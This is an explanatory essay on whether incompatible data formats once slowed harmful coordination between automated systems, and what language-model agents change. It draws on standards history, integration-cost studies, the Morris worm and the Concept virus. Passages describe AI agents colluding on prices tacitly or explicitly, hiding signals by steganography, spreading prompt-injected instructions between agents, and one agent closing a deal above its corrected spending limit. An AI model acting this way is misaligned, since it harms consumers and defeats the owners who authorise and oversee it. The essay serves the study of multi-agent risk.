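# Incompatible formats as an unplanned safety brake on coordinated automated systems

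## What does it mean to say that incompatible formats were a safeguard?

Computer systems exchange data in formats, or schemas, which are fixed specifications of the fields a message may contain and the values each field may take. Organisations mostly choose their formats separately, so for decades systems from different makers could work together only after people had agreed on a common format or written software to translate. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and write almost any format as well as ordinary prose, so much of this work is disappearing. That may make harmful coordination between machines easier. For example, pricing programs can keep prices high together, and a fault or an attack can spread from one company's software to another's. On this view, incompatible formats were a nuisance but also acted as an unplanned safety brake, because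 systems that cannot exchange messages cannot easily coordinate.

A hypothetical builders' merchant buys from a plumbing wholesaler. The wholesaler's stock system writes a nightly file that lists a brass valve as item 40-117, counts it in boxes of twelve and puts the day first in dates. The merchant's ordering system lists the same valve as BV10, counts single pieces and puts the month first. Neither program can use the other's files. Someone has to write an adapter, software that translates between the formats by looking up each item code in a table, multiplying the quantity by twelve and rearranging the date. They also have to update the adapter whenever the wholesaler adds a field or changes the size of a box. The integration cost is everything the two firms spend to connect their systems and keep them connected. Where that cost exceeds what the connection is worth, a clerk copies the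 data by hand from one system to the other.

Each firm could now use an AI agent, a language model that plans, uses software tools and acts over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes the core of such a system as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. The merchant's agent can write, in English, that it needs 400 ten-millimetre brass valves by the fourteenth. The wholesaler's agent checks the stock and answers in English, though nobody has built anything for this pair of firms. They have a natural-language interface, a connection that carries ordinary text instead of messages in an agreed format, with no list of permitted fields. The wholesaler's agent can also write to a rival wholesaler's agent, although nobody would have commissioned an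 adapter to connect them, and propose that neither firm sell valves below a certain price.

Arrangements like this are still uncommon. In 2026, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations were running many agents but seldom connecting them on purpose.

Interoperability is the ability of systems to exchange data and interpret it the same way. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) follows the usual division into syntactic interoperability, which requires agreement on formats and communication protocols, and semantic interoperability, which requires both sides to give the data the same meaning. The first does not guarantee the second. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things to two firms even inside a shared schema. For the wholesaler it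 might be the day the valves leave the warehouse, and for the merchant the day they arrive. Each agent acts on its own reading, and neither reports an error. The same misunderstanding can happen when agents communicate in English.

An inter-agent channel is any path by which one agent's output reaches another agent. Examples include direct messages, files that both agents can edit, and public price lists.

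### Four premises

The claim that incompatibility was a safeguard bundles together four statements, and it needs all of them:

1. Incompatibility made connection costly.
2. That cost prevented some harmful coordination.
3. Language models remove the cost.
4. No other barrier does the same work.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check. Integration budgets and abandoned projects support it, while a record of firms connecting cheaply whenever they wished would be evidence against it. Marro and Torr hold that many connections are never made because building and maintaining them would cost more than the expected benefit. They add that some companies deliberately keep their systems closed, since customers who cannot take their data elsewhere tend to stay. Part of the cost of connecting was therefore planned, but for profit rather than safety.

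Premise 2 is much harder to support, because harm that never happened leaves no record. The best evidence would be that, among similar firms, those that adopted a common format later had systems that colluded more often, or failures that spread further, than those that did not. An attack that stopped where the format changed would be weaker evidence. Cases of machines colluding through rigid formats, or with no messages at all, would count against the premise.

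There is also a reason in principle to doubt premise 2 where the wrongdoing is deliberate, because a cost deters only those who expect to gain less than they would have to pay. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists high stakes and clear mutual gains among the conditions that favour collusion. In one of its cases, the European Commission fined several truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016 for coordinating their prices for years. Firms with that much at stake could have afforded an adapter, or could have coordinated by telephone. The premise is more plausible for unintended harm, because no one pays for an adapter in order to pass on a fault or to let two pricing programs drift into a shared strategy. If the connection was not worth building for some ordinary commercial reason, it did not exist, and there was one fewer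 path for unintended harm.

Marro and Torr argue for premise 3. They say agents can work out how the fields in two schemas correspond, write the connecting code and operate web pages meant for people, which leads to what they call "universal interoperability". *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) makes a similar case for road traffic: a vehicle with a suitable model can exchange messages with other vehicles, roadside equipment and pedestrians without first negotiating a custom protocol, whatever its sensors or planning software. Errors of meaning are evidence against the premise. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) points to evidence that natural language lets meanings drift and roles blur in systems with several roles and delegated tasks. Marro and Torr also concede that agents sometimes invent a correspondence between fields or drop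 a critical field, which corrupts data without anyone noticing.

These findings are compatible if it has become easy for systems to make first contact but not to work together reliably. The difference matters for safety because harmful coordination may need less precision than useful coordination. For example, a delivery schedule fails if the two sides read one date differently, but an understanding not to sell below nine euros can still work when they are confused about much else.

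For premise 4, the obvious alternative safeguards are the defences that societies already use against human cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort these into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. None of them depends on data formats. In the trucks case, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel, and that kind of incentive works whatever language the conspirators use. If such defences work equally well against collusion between AI agents, making formats compatible removes little protection.

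They may not hold equally well. Idowu and colleagues describe how a developer could respond to a penalty on one model by releasing a near-copy with slightly altered parameters and a clean reputation. They also describe how hard it is to trace a collusive outcome to particular parts of a model or its training. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent. But its owner, a person or a company, can still lose money to a fine, provided that an investigator can connect the agent's conduct to the owner. The strongest additional support for premise 4 would be cases in which harm followed once formats stopped being an obstacle, even though law and monitoring were in force.

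### Four kinds of coordination

The word "coordination" covers several things that have little in common, and the claim may be true of one and false of another.

Authorised joint work is coordination that the owners on both sides want, such as the order for valves. Here incompatibility was mainly a loss, though it left a person between the two systems, which might count as protection. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant 10,000, and corrects the limit in its own records. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A clerk keying in the order might have caught the discrepancy, or might have typed it in without thinking. Authorised work may also have effects that no owner chose. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues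 (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that high costs of deploying agents keep their networks sparse and so delay the rise of general abilities that no single agent has.

Faults and malicious instructions can spread without any agreement among the agents. Malicious instructions usually spread through prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Reid and colleagues describe a "cascading infection", in which each agent that reads the planted text passes it on to the agents it deals with. A stock system that accepts only item codes and quantities has no field for such text, but it can still accept a wrong quantity in the correct format. Incompatibility could therefore have stopped both faults and malicious instructions where no connection existed. A working adapter would still have kept out most written instructions, but it would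 have let plain errors through.

Collusion is a narrower idea. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It distinguishes collusion from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate.

Tacit collusion is forbidden coordination that the parties reach by observing and reacting to one another's actions, without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with sales agents in an online marketplace. Each agent finds that rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise, so it stops undercutting them, and prices settle well above the competitive level. Because the agents send no messages, incompatible formats could have hindered them only by making it harder to observe one another. Idowu and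 colleagues list the ability to observe one another among the conditions that make collusion easier, and a price list that a rival's software could not read would have reduced that ability.

In explicit collusion, the parties communicate to reach the forbidden coordination, as the two wholesalers' agents do when they settle on a minimum price. Steganography, in which agents conceal a signal in innocent-looking text, also counts because a signal still passes. Of the four kinds, explicit collusion is the one that a fixed format should hamper most directly. Reid and colleagues list structured messages among the controls on collusion, reasoning that agents without free-form language have fewer channels for open conspiracy. Hammond and colleagues expect the boundary between explicit and tacit collusion to blur for agents whose communication looks nothing like human speech. They also observe that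 two agents' decisions can move together because of a common cause. For example, two copies of one model might settle on the same price without communicating.

### Why "brake" is the wrong word

A designed brake has a trigger, stops selected actions and can be released. Reid and colleagues propose circuit breakers of this kind for agents that draw on a shared resource. When total use passes a threshold, the platform slows or limits the agents' requests, or pauses the whole system, and it can lift the restriction once use falls.

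Incompatibility had none of these features. It was in force at all times, not only in a crisis. It obstructed the order for valves as much as a pact between wholesalers. An adapter removed it between two systems for good and bad purposes, and no operator could restore it in an emergency.

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) offers a closer match from legal theory. It distinguishes a fence, which someone builds to keep people out, from "latent structural constraints", difficulties that arise from the state of technology and keep some conduct from becoming widespread. People expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because onlookers cannot see into it from a distance. Similarly, the work of gathering and comparing scattered records protected anonymity. These constraints block some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. They can also vanish suddenly when new technology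 makes the constrained conduct easier, often before lawmakers notice that anything depended on them.

Surden proposes that policymakers ask what explicit right or rule would have existed if society had used law, rather than practical difficulty, to limit a behavior. For incompatible formats, the answer depends on the harm. Price-fixing was already illegal, which weakens the suggestion that society was relying on incompatible software to prevent it. It is a more open question whether society relied on incompatibility to prevent harms that no one had thought to forbid.

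Research on industrial accidents makes a similar distinction. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes Charles Perrow's 1984 theory that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes the next. In tightly coupled systems the buffers are "designed-in, deliberate". Loosely coupled systems also have buffers that are "fortuitously available": a university can find a substitute for an absent teacher, although nobody designed the timetable for that purpose. Incompatible formats are fortuitous buffers. If easy connection couples systems more tightly, such buffers become scarcer, and protection has to come from buffers that someone installs.

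"Unplanned safeguard" is therefore the more exact term. It means a difficulty or limit that prevents some harm, although nobody introduced it for that purpose. The term does not specify how much harm was prevented.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole claim directly. The closest published statement is in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts the free-form exchanges of modern agents with the rigidly defined interfaces of older distributed systems. The paper argues that agents need free-form exchange to handle varied tasks, but that it also enables secret collusion and coordinated attacks. It does not measure this effect, and its stated aim is to anticipate threats that such systems make possible but few people have yet observed in practice. A direct test would compare the same agents, with the same incentives, when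 confined to a fixed format and when free to write what they like. It would also need a record of how often integration costs had kept real systems from being connected. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the cost of past integration projects, failures that spread between systems or stopped at a boundary, price-fixing cases that involved software, and experiments that vary what agents can say to each other.

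## How much did incompatible formats cost, and which connections did the cost prevent?

Standards bodies have worked on common data formats since the 1970s. Their standards made connecting systems much cheaper but seldom removed the need for adapters, because two systems could follow the same standard and still interpret the data differently.

### What the standards left open

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of business documents such as orders and invoices between companies' computers. A North American committee called X12 began writing formats for it in 1979, and the United Nations backed a separate standard, EDIFACT, in the 1980s. Both divide a document into short coded segments, but the codes differ, so a company trading on both sides of the Atlantic often had to support both. Companies using the same standard still had details to settle. An X12 purchase order has separate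 places for the seller's and buyer's part numbers, so the wholesaler and the merchant in the earlier example could enter 40-117 and BV10, but someone would still have to maintain the table linking them. Many fields are optional, and large retailers issued their own guides to the ones suppliers had to fill in.

The Object Management Group, an industry consortium, introduced CORBA in 1991. CORBA let one running program call operations in another, even if the two ran on different machines and were written in different programming languages. Developers described the operations in a common interface language, which fixed their names and the types of data they accepted. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The Interoperability Problem*, treat translation between programming languages and shared meaning as separate layers of the problem. They give the example of two programs that label a book's title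 "title" and "book_title". A person immediately sees that the labels refer to the same thing, but translating between programming languages does not establish that.

In the early 2000s companies turned to SOAP, a set of rules for calling another company's software over the web with messages in XML, a general-purpose text format. Related standards covered security and reliable delivery. Marro and Torr write that the complexity of this approach eventually led developers to a simpler style called REST, which uses the web's ordinary commands for fetching, sending, replacing and deleting data. Amazon, Google and Facebook adopted it. REST succeeded partly because it standardised less, but each company still chose its own data fields, so a program written for one company's service did not work with another's.

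Hospitals went through a similar sequence. Version 2 of HL7, a family of health data standards, dates from the late 1980s and gave laboratories, wards and billing departments a common structure for messages such as admissions and test results. It also left many fields optional and let each site add custom segments, so people connecting two hospital systems usually had to start by negotiating over how each had used the standard. Version 3 was meant to fix the meaning of the data through a detailed model of health care, but its complexity limited its use. Its successor, FHIR, returned to simpler messages and adopted web methods.

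### Why the agent languages saw little use

Researchers working on software agents made the most ambitious attempt to standardise meaning. Their Knowledge Sharing Effort, which US government agencies began funding around 1990, was meant to let programs exchange knowledge regardless of their internal design. It produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML).

*History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou and Finin) gives an example in which one agent asks another for the price of IBM shares. The message begins with its type, "ask-one", which marks it as a question. Other fields name the sender, the receiver, the language of the question and the ontology, a set of definitions for the terms in a subject area, here stock prices. A content field holds the question. The reply has the type "tell" and gives the price as 114. KQML software reads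 the outer fields but ignores the content, except to find where it ends. *Conversational Agents* (Huhns and Singh, 1997) says that KQML structures the messages and leaves agent designers to worry about what is in them.

In 1996 companies and universities set up the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) to write a fuller standard. *FIPA*, a 1999 introduction to the foundation's work, describes agent technology as a promising way to shift the work of interoperability from programmers to the programs themselves. Marro and Torr now expect something similar from language models. The FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL) had 22 message types (*CBCL*, 2026), each formally defined in terms of the agents' beliefs and intentions. To send an "inform" message, for instance, an agent must believe the statement, must not already think the receiver knows whether it is true, and must intend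 the receiver to believe it.

These definitions were hard to put into practice. Suppose the wholesaler's agent informs the merchant's agent that 400 valves are in stock. The wholesaler's software has a number in a database and nothing that clearly counts as a belief, so an outsider cannot check whether the message followed the rules. Labrou and Finin add that the logics behind the definitions often had no efficient implementation, or could not be computed at all. Programmers then relied on their own understanding of "inform", so two agents that claimed to use the language could behave differently.

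Later researchers proposed defining messages by their public effects instead. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where a foul call changes the state of the game if it comes from the referee but not if it comes from a fan. Under this approach, a price quote is a commitment by the seller, which others can check against what the seller does next. Chopra (2025), writing to a web standards mailing list, called the older definitions "ill-conceived" and urged developers of today's agents not to repeat the mistake.

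Even with better definitions of "inform" and "request", the two sides would have needed a shared vocabulary for valves, boxes and delivery dates. FIPA-ACL had a field for naming the ontology, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) observes that this "named the problem without solving it". People still had to write the ontology and persuade others to use it. *CBCL* notes that the designer of Ontolingua, the best-known tool for the job, left open how communities would agree on an ontology. Writing knowledge down by hand was also slow. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call this the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" and regard it as the main obstacle to the wider use of older knowledge-based programs.

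There were also commercial obstacles. FIPA-OS's 1999 presentation *FIPA and the Internet Revolution* listed the lack of a reference implementation and of any way to verify that a product met the standard, and acknowledged that few people had seen FIPA applications work together. Each project also built its own services for naming and finding agents. Labrou and Finin blame small differences in such conventions for much of the failure to interoperate among systems that used the same language. KQML and FIPA-ACL had the same syntax, yet an exact translation between their message types was impossible.

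*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributes FIPA-ACL's confinement to academic and defence projects to the complexity of managing ontologies and to verbose XML encodings. The XML explanation seems weaker. Companies accepted verbose XML in SOAP for years, and Labrou and Finin recommended XML for agent languages, which had developed apart from the web, because it would let developers use ordinary web tools. The work of agreeing on vocabularies is a better explanation. That problem persists because newer agent protocols such as MCP and A2A also standardise the outer message and leave its meaning to the agents.

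### The arithmetic of adapters

Linking every pair among n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 two-way adapters, or 190 for twenty systems. If each system instead converts to and from one standard format, twenty adapters are enough. *Interoperability Cost Analysis of the U.S. Automotive Supply Chain* (Brunnermeier and Martin, 1999) counts one-way translators, which doubles the figures to 380 and 40.

At an assumed 50,000 dollars per two-way adapter, linking each pair of the twenty systems separately would cost 9.5 million dollars, while linking them all through the standard would cost 1 million. The gap widens as systems are added, because a twenty-first system would need 20 new adapters with separate links but only one with the standard. If one of the original twenty changed its format, programmers would have to revise 19 adapters with separate links, or one with the standard.

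The comparison overstates the advantage of standards in two ways. Few networks need every possible link, and a company with three trading partners may find three adapters cheaper than a standard. It also assumes that the standard can carry everything the systems need to exchange. Brunnermeier and Martin report a test of 61 transfers of design files between four computer-aided design systems. An older neutral format, IGES, preserved on average 69 percent of the surface area of the original models. The newer STEP format preserved 80 percent, but engineers still had to repair what was missing.

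A standard also removes the need to decide on each link separately. Someone has to choose and pay for each of the 190 separate adapters, but paying for 20 systems to support a standard makes all 190 links possible, including ones nobody has considered. Long before language models appeared, industries with a widely used standard had given up much of whatever protection the cost of separate adapters offered.

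### What companies paid

The most careful estimates of integration costs come from studies for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one, Brunnermeier and Martin examined how American carmakers and their suppliers exchanged design data. Chrysler required its main suppliers to use one design system, Ford was moving to a second and General Motors favoured a third, so a supplier to all three had to maintain several systems or buy translation software. They interviewed representatives of two of the three big carmakers, five suppliers and three toolmakers. They asked how much labour, equipment and material each kind of problem took, added the cost of delays to new models, and estimated a total of about 1.05 billion dollars a year for the industry. As a check, they asked executives to estimate the total directly, which gave 1.02 billion.

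The close match between the two totals is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because both include the same 90 million dollars for delays and both rely on estimates from people at a handful of companies. The true cost may well have been higher, since the researchers left out small suppliers and much of what companies had invested in their own solutions.

Repairing or re-entering unusable files and similar work after the event accounted for 86 percent of the first estimate, and prevention for 5 percent. So most of the money was spent on exchanges that took place despite incompatible formats. One carmaker estimated that it made up to 453,000 exchanges of design data a year, internally and with its suppliers.

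A bad translation between formats did not reliably stop the work. Brunnermeier and Martin cite a 1991 survey of Michigan toolmakers, who had to repair the design data they received in about 51 percent of jobs and recreate it in another 25 percent. In about 15 percent of cases, they found the errors only after cutting the tooling and had to scrap it.

*Cost Analysis of Inadequate Interoperability in the U.S. Capital Facilities Industry* (Gallaher, O'Connor and colleagues, 2004) estimated that inadequate interoperability in large commercial, institutional and industrial buildings cost 15.8 billion dollars in 2002, or between 1 and 2 percent of the industry's revenue. Owners and operators bore about two-thirds of this, mostly while running and maintaining finished buildings. The estimate compares existing practice with a hypothetical industry in which people enter each piece of information once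 and everyone who needs it has it immediately. The study estimated costs per square foot from an internet survey and 105 interviews covering 70 organisations, then scaled them up to the whole country.

This figure is the estimated cost of falling short of a perfect system, which no standard could have delivered. It also covers more than software formats, since the study included redundant paper records. Some of its parts are based on little evidence. For example, the study assigns 2.2 billion dollars to specialist fabricators and suppliers, although only five interviewees came from that group.

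Estimates also depend heavily on how much of a business they cover. A later study for NIST, described in IndustryWeek's *Study Poor Technology Infrastructure Costs Manufacturers Millions*, covered supply-chain information more broadly and put the annual cost at more than $5 billion for the car industry and nearly $3.9 billion for electronics.

Together the studies strongly support the claim that incompatibility made connection costly, but they offer little evidence about connections that companies never made. Gallaher and colleagues heard about lost opportunities in their interviews but left them out of the total because any figure would have been too speculative. Brunnermeier and Martin come closest to describing a prevented connection. Buying and learning a carmaker's design system is largely a fixed cost, and a small supplier has few orders to spread it over. Requiring suppliers to use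 that system could therefore keep small companies out of the market altogether.

### Which connections a high cost prevents

A simple model helps where evidence is missing. In this model, people build a connection only if it is worth more to them than it costs. The table applies this rule to nine possible connections around the builders' merchant, first at a cost of $50,000 and then at $500. The values are invented, and each is what the connection would be worth to whoever would pay for it.

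| Possible connection | Value in dollars | Built at 50,000? | Built at 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wholesalers, secret agreement on minimum prices | 2,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant and main wholesaler, daily orders | 400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant and bank, payments | 90,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Two shops' pricing programs, each reading the other's prices | 6,000 | No | Yes |
| Fraudster and merchant's accounts system, small false invoices | 4,000 | No | Yes |
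| Merchant and self-employed plumber, orders | 3,000 | No | Yes |
| Valve maker and local plumbers, safety recalls | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| Merchant and charity, surplus stock | 800 | No | Yes |
| Merchant and school, leftover timber | 200 | No | No |

Three connections exist at the higher cost, including the cartel, and eight exist at the lower cost. Of the five new ones, three are useful, one is a fraud, and one may let two pricing programs drift into keeping prices high.

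The cost therefore filtered connections by their value to the people paying, regardless of harm to anyone else. The wholesalers could pay 50,000 dollars out of the first few weeks' profit from their agreement, while the valve maker could not justify the same sum to warn plumbers about a faulty part. The useful connections that a high cost blocks often benefit someone other than the payer. Brunnermeier and Martin found this even within ordinary business, where a supplier pays for the extra time needed to prepare clean design data and its customers get much of the benefit.

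The cost of an adapter would still have stopped frauds too small to repay it, along with accidental harm through connections worth little to their owners. Cheaper technology removes that protection, but in the example it also saves the merchant 99,000 dollars on its two existing legitimate connections and allows three new useful ones worth 4,300 dollars more than they cost. It would do more harm than good only if the new harmful connections cost other people more than about 103,000 dollars. These values are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. No study has collected the real ones.

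The model also treats each connection as a separate decision. But a fraudster who can reuse one method against thousands of companies would compare its cost with the combined takings, so even an expensive adapter might have been profitable if all the victims used the same format. Variety among formats would have protected these companies more than the price of any one adapter.

### Incompatibility as a business strategy

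Part of the cost was deliberate. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would benefit society as a whole, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. For example, if a messaging service with 90 users connects to a rival with 10, customers of both can reach 100 people. The large service's customers gain access to only 10 more people, and the service loses its main advantage over the rival. If the services stay separate, a customer who leaves the large one loses most of their contacts. Economists call such losses switching costs, and they call the customer's resulting dependence on the service lock-in.

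Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner extended the analysis to adapters in 1992. They found that a firm with sole control of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion expensive. Adapters can also make the outcome worse, they found, because users who can get by with an imperfect adapter have less reason to agree on one technology. By the same logic, cheap translation by language models could weaken the pressure on companies to adopt common standards.

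Another interpretation of the history is that incompatible formats mainly protected dominant firms from competition, and any protection for the public was incidental. Some evidence from the car industry supports this. Brunnermeier and Martin report that makers of design software were reluctant to disclose the details a rival would need to build a direct translator. Marro and Torr cite studies of platform markets in which lower switching costs are associated with more customers leaving and stronger competition, although they note that other researchers doubt this holds everywhere.

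The rival reading fits the construction industry less well. Gallaher and colleagues attribute the industry's problems to its many small companies, continued reliance on paper and weak incentives to improve, and they describe no dominant firm. Carmakers widely agreed that a neutral format such as STEP was the best solution but were slow to invest in it, partly because each company would have paid for a benefit that went to all. The rival reading is most convincing where one firm controlled an interface that others needed, but elsewhere incompatibility could persist without anyone gaining much from it.

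Where a dominant firm did control the interface, it decided who could connect according to its commercial interests. It had reason to shut out a harmless competitor and admit a profitable partner. It might also block fraudsters who would drive customers away, but that protection came from its control over access, which is also possible with an open format. Marro and Torr warn that cheap translation may not end this power. If a few companies supply the agents that connect everything else, customers may become locked in to them instead.

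Regulators have mostly treated closed interfaces as a problem to correct. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the specifications that competitors needed to make their software work with Windows. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave people the right to obtain their personal data in a "structured, commonly used, machine-readable" format, and the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act restricts practices that block the exchange of health information.

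Some of these rules replaced the old obstacle with a deliberate control. The Digital Markets Act requires messaging services to preserve their level of security, including end-to-end encryption, when they connect. Britain's Open Banking programme made the largest banks offer a standard interface through which customers can share account data with other companies. Those companies do not need a separate adapter for each bank, but the Financial Conduct Authority must authorise them before they can access customers' accounts through the interface.

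## Has incompatibility ever protected people from connected machines?

Malware provides some of the clearest evidence, because its creators generally want to reach as many machines as they can, and investigators can sometimes tell which machines were unaffected and why.

### The worm that ran on two kinds of computer

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without any action by their users. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mainly for research. They all followed the same rules for exchanging messages, so the worm could try to contact any of them. But it could run only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers that used versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's.

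*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how the worm spread. It got in through a flaw in a mail program or in "finger", a program for looking up users. It also guessed passwords and used accounts that accepted logins from trusted machines without a password. It then sent 99 lines of source code, which the target computer compiled into a small program. That program fetched two finished copies of the worm, one in the Sun's machine instructions and one in the VAX's, and tried each in turn, and the attack failed if neither ran.

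The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers has a weak basis. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) recall that colleagues at MIT told a television crew that 10 percent of the institute's 2,000 computers were infected. The rate was "a pure guess", and some reporters applied it to the whole internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users and estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, or roughly 2 to 5 percent. Spafford also puts the share below 5 percent.

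Incompatibility explains only part of that low share. Some administrators had switched off the vulnerable mail feature. People also noticed the worm because it kept reinfecting machines until they became very slow, and programmers had removed it from most sites within two days. Still, Eichin and Rochlis judge that most computers on the network "were never in danger", even though the worm attacked the most common operating system and the two most common types of machine.

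This protection depended on how much work one programmer had done. The finger attack infected VAXes but only crashed the finger program on Suns, and Spafford notes that working code for Suns "could have been written in a matter of hours". The worm could carry 20 files but carried only three. Later attackers did the extra work. In 2016 the creators of Mirai, a program that took over cameras, video recorders and home routers, compiled it for many kinds of processor, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices.

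Differences between processors and operating systems stopped the Morris worm. The computers all used the same message formats, which the worm used to spread. The case therefore supports the idea that differences between machines can limit harm, but it provides little evidence about differences between data formats.

Variety also slowed the repair. Officials at one computer maker told GAO that the company sold machines with three or four designs, each with several versions of Unix, and had to distribute about 12 different patches for a single flaw. Spafford argues against promoting incompatible software as a defence, because it would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to help. Eichin and Rochlis favour variety, but found that sites which disconnected from the network hurt themselves because they could no longer receive fixes.

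### The virus that needed only Word

In the summer of 1995, a virus called Concept was able to infect both Windows and Macintosh computers without a separate version for each. Most earlier viruses were programs for one operating system. Krukov's *In the Beginning was the Word* (1996) counts about 10,000 for Microsoft's DOS, between 100 and 200 for the Macintosh and fewer than 20 for Windows. Concept consisted of macros, small programs stored inside a document and run by Microsoft Word itself. It worked on both systems because Word used the same documents and macro language on each.

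When someone opened an infected document, one macro ran automatically and copied the virus into Word's default template. From then on, Word added the virus to each document the user saved with "Save As". Concept did no deliberate damage. CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer security team, explained that such viruses were still a serious threat because people passed documents around an organisation far more than programs, and most did not scan them.

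The virus researcher Joe Wells writes in *Concept* that the Concept virus was probably the most common in the world within a year. He attributes its speed mostly to CD-ROMs from Microsoft and Digital Equipment Corporation that accidentally carried it. A shared format made the spread possible, but the CD-ROMs also gave the virus an unusually good start.

Wells also notes that Concept, which used English macro commands, did not work in editions of Word whose macro language was in another language. Microsoft had translated the commands for its customers' convenience, which made the macros incompatible. This is the closest case to an incompatible format acting as an unplanned safeguard. The protection ended when Office 97 introduced a macro language with English keywords in every edition, so neither companies nor virus writers had to rewrite their macros for each country.

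A format could also protect people by being rarely shared. Krukov mentions a virus for AmiPro, a competing word processor, but few people exchanged AmiPro documents, so the virus had little chance to spread.

Word's file format hindered antivirus companies more than it hindered the Concept virus. Microsoft had not published the format's details, so the companies had to work out where a document stored its macros before they could search for them. The virus's author did not need to know this, because Word read and wrote the macros itself. Wells cites a July 1996 magazine test in which 8 of 24 antivirus products, on their default settings, missed Concept.

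### Is variety a defence?

By 2003 Windows ran on most of the world's personal computers. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that this uniformity was dangerous because an attack that worked on one Windows computer could work on nearly all of them at once. They compared it to a monoculture, a field planted with a single variety of crop. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the report. Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after co-writing it, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

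Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers, and each operating system has a 10 percent chance of being successfully attacked in a given year. Suppose also that the attacks are independent and that a successful attack disables every computer using that system. With one operating system, the organisation has a 10 percent chance of losing all 1,000 computers. If it divides them equally among ten systems, it still loses 100 computers a year on average, but the chance of losing them all falls to one in ten billion. However, the chance of losing any computers rises from 10 to 65 percent.

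Using a variety of software helps if an organisation can survive losing 100 computers but not 1,000, but it does harm if an intruder who controls any one computer can use it to reach the rest. Bruce Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, makes this objection to an argument he helped write in 2003. He adds that maintaining several systems takes more money and expertise, and that one system set up by experts can be safer than two set up by people who know them less well. Computers with the same operating system also differ in their settings, updates and surrounding networks. By his figures, the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

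Bradner (2004) called the reasoning about monocultures "accurate but irrelevant", because an organisation would struggle to find more than three operating systems to choose from. Even three equal groups would cut the chance of losing everything in the example above to one in a thousand. Real operating systems share some code, though, so their failures are not fully independent.

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers, and experts met to consider the risk. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports that they advised going ahead. They believed that most attacks exploited badly chosen settings, which a single expert configuration would largely prevent. They expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the software itself, where uniformity would be a weakness, so they also recommended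 artificial diversity, which automatically makes random changes to the internal layout of each copy of a program. An attack that relies on finding an instruction at a particular place in memory then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it.

Microsoft added this kind of randomisation to Windows Vista. Two randomised computers can still open the same files and exchange the same messages, so this defence does not require incompatibility. Similarly, one remedy in *CyberInsecurity* was to make Microsoft publish its interfaces so that people could use different software and still work together. On this account, closed formats had helped create the monoculture, because the easiest way to read a colleague's files was to buy the same program.

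On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The update did not affect Mac or Linux computers running CrowdStrike's software. The original monoculture argument fits this case better than it fits deliberate attacks, because a faulty update, unlike an attacker, does not adapt to the machines it missed.

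### Scattered records

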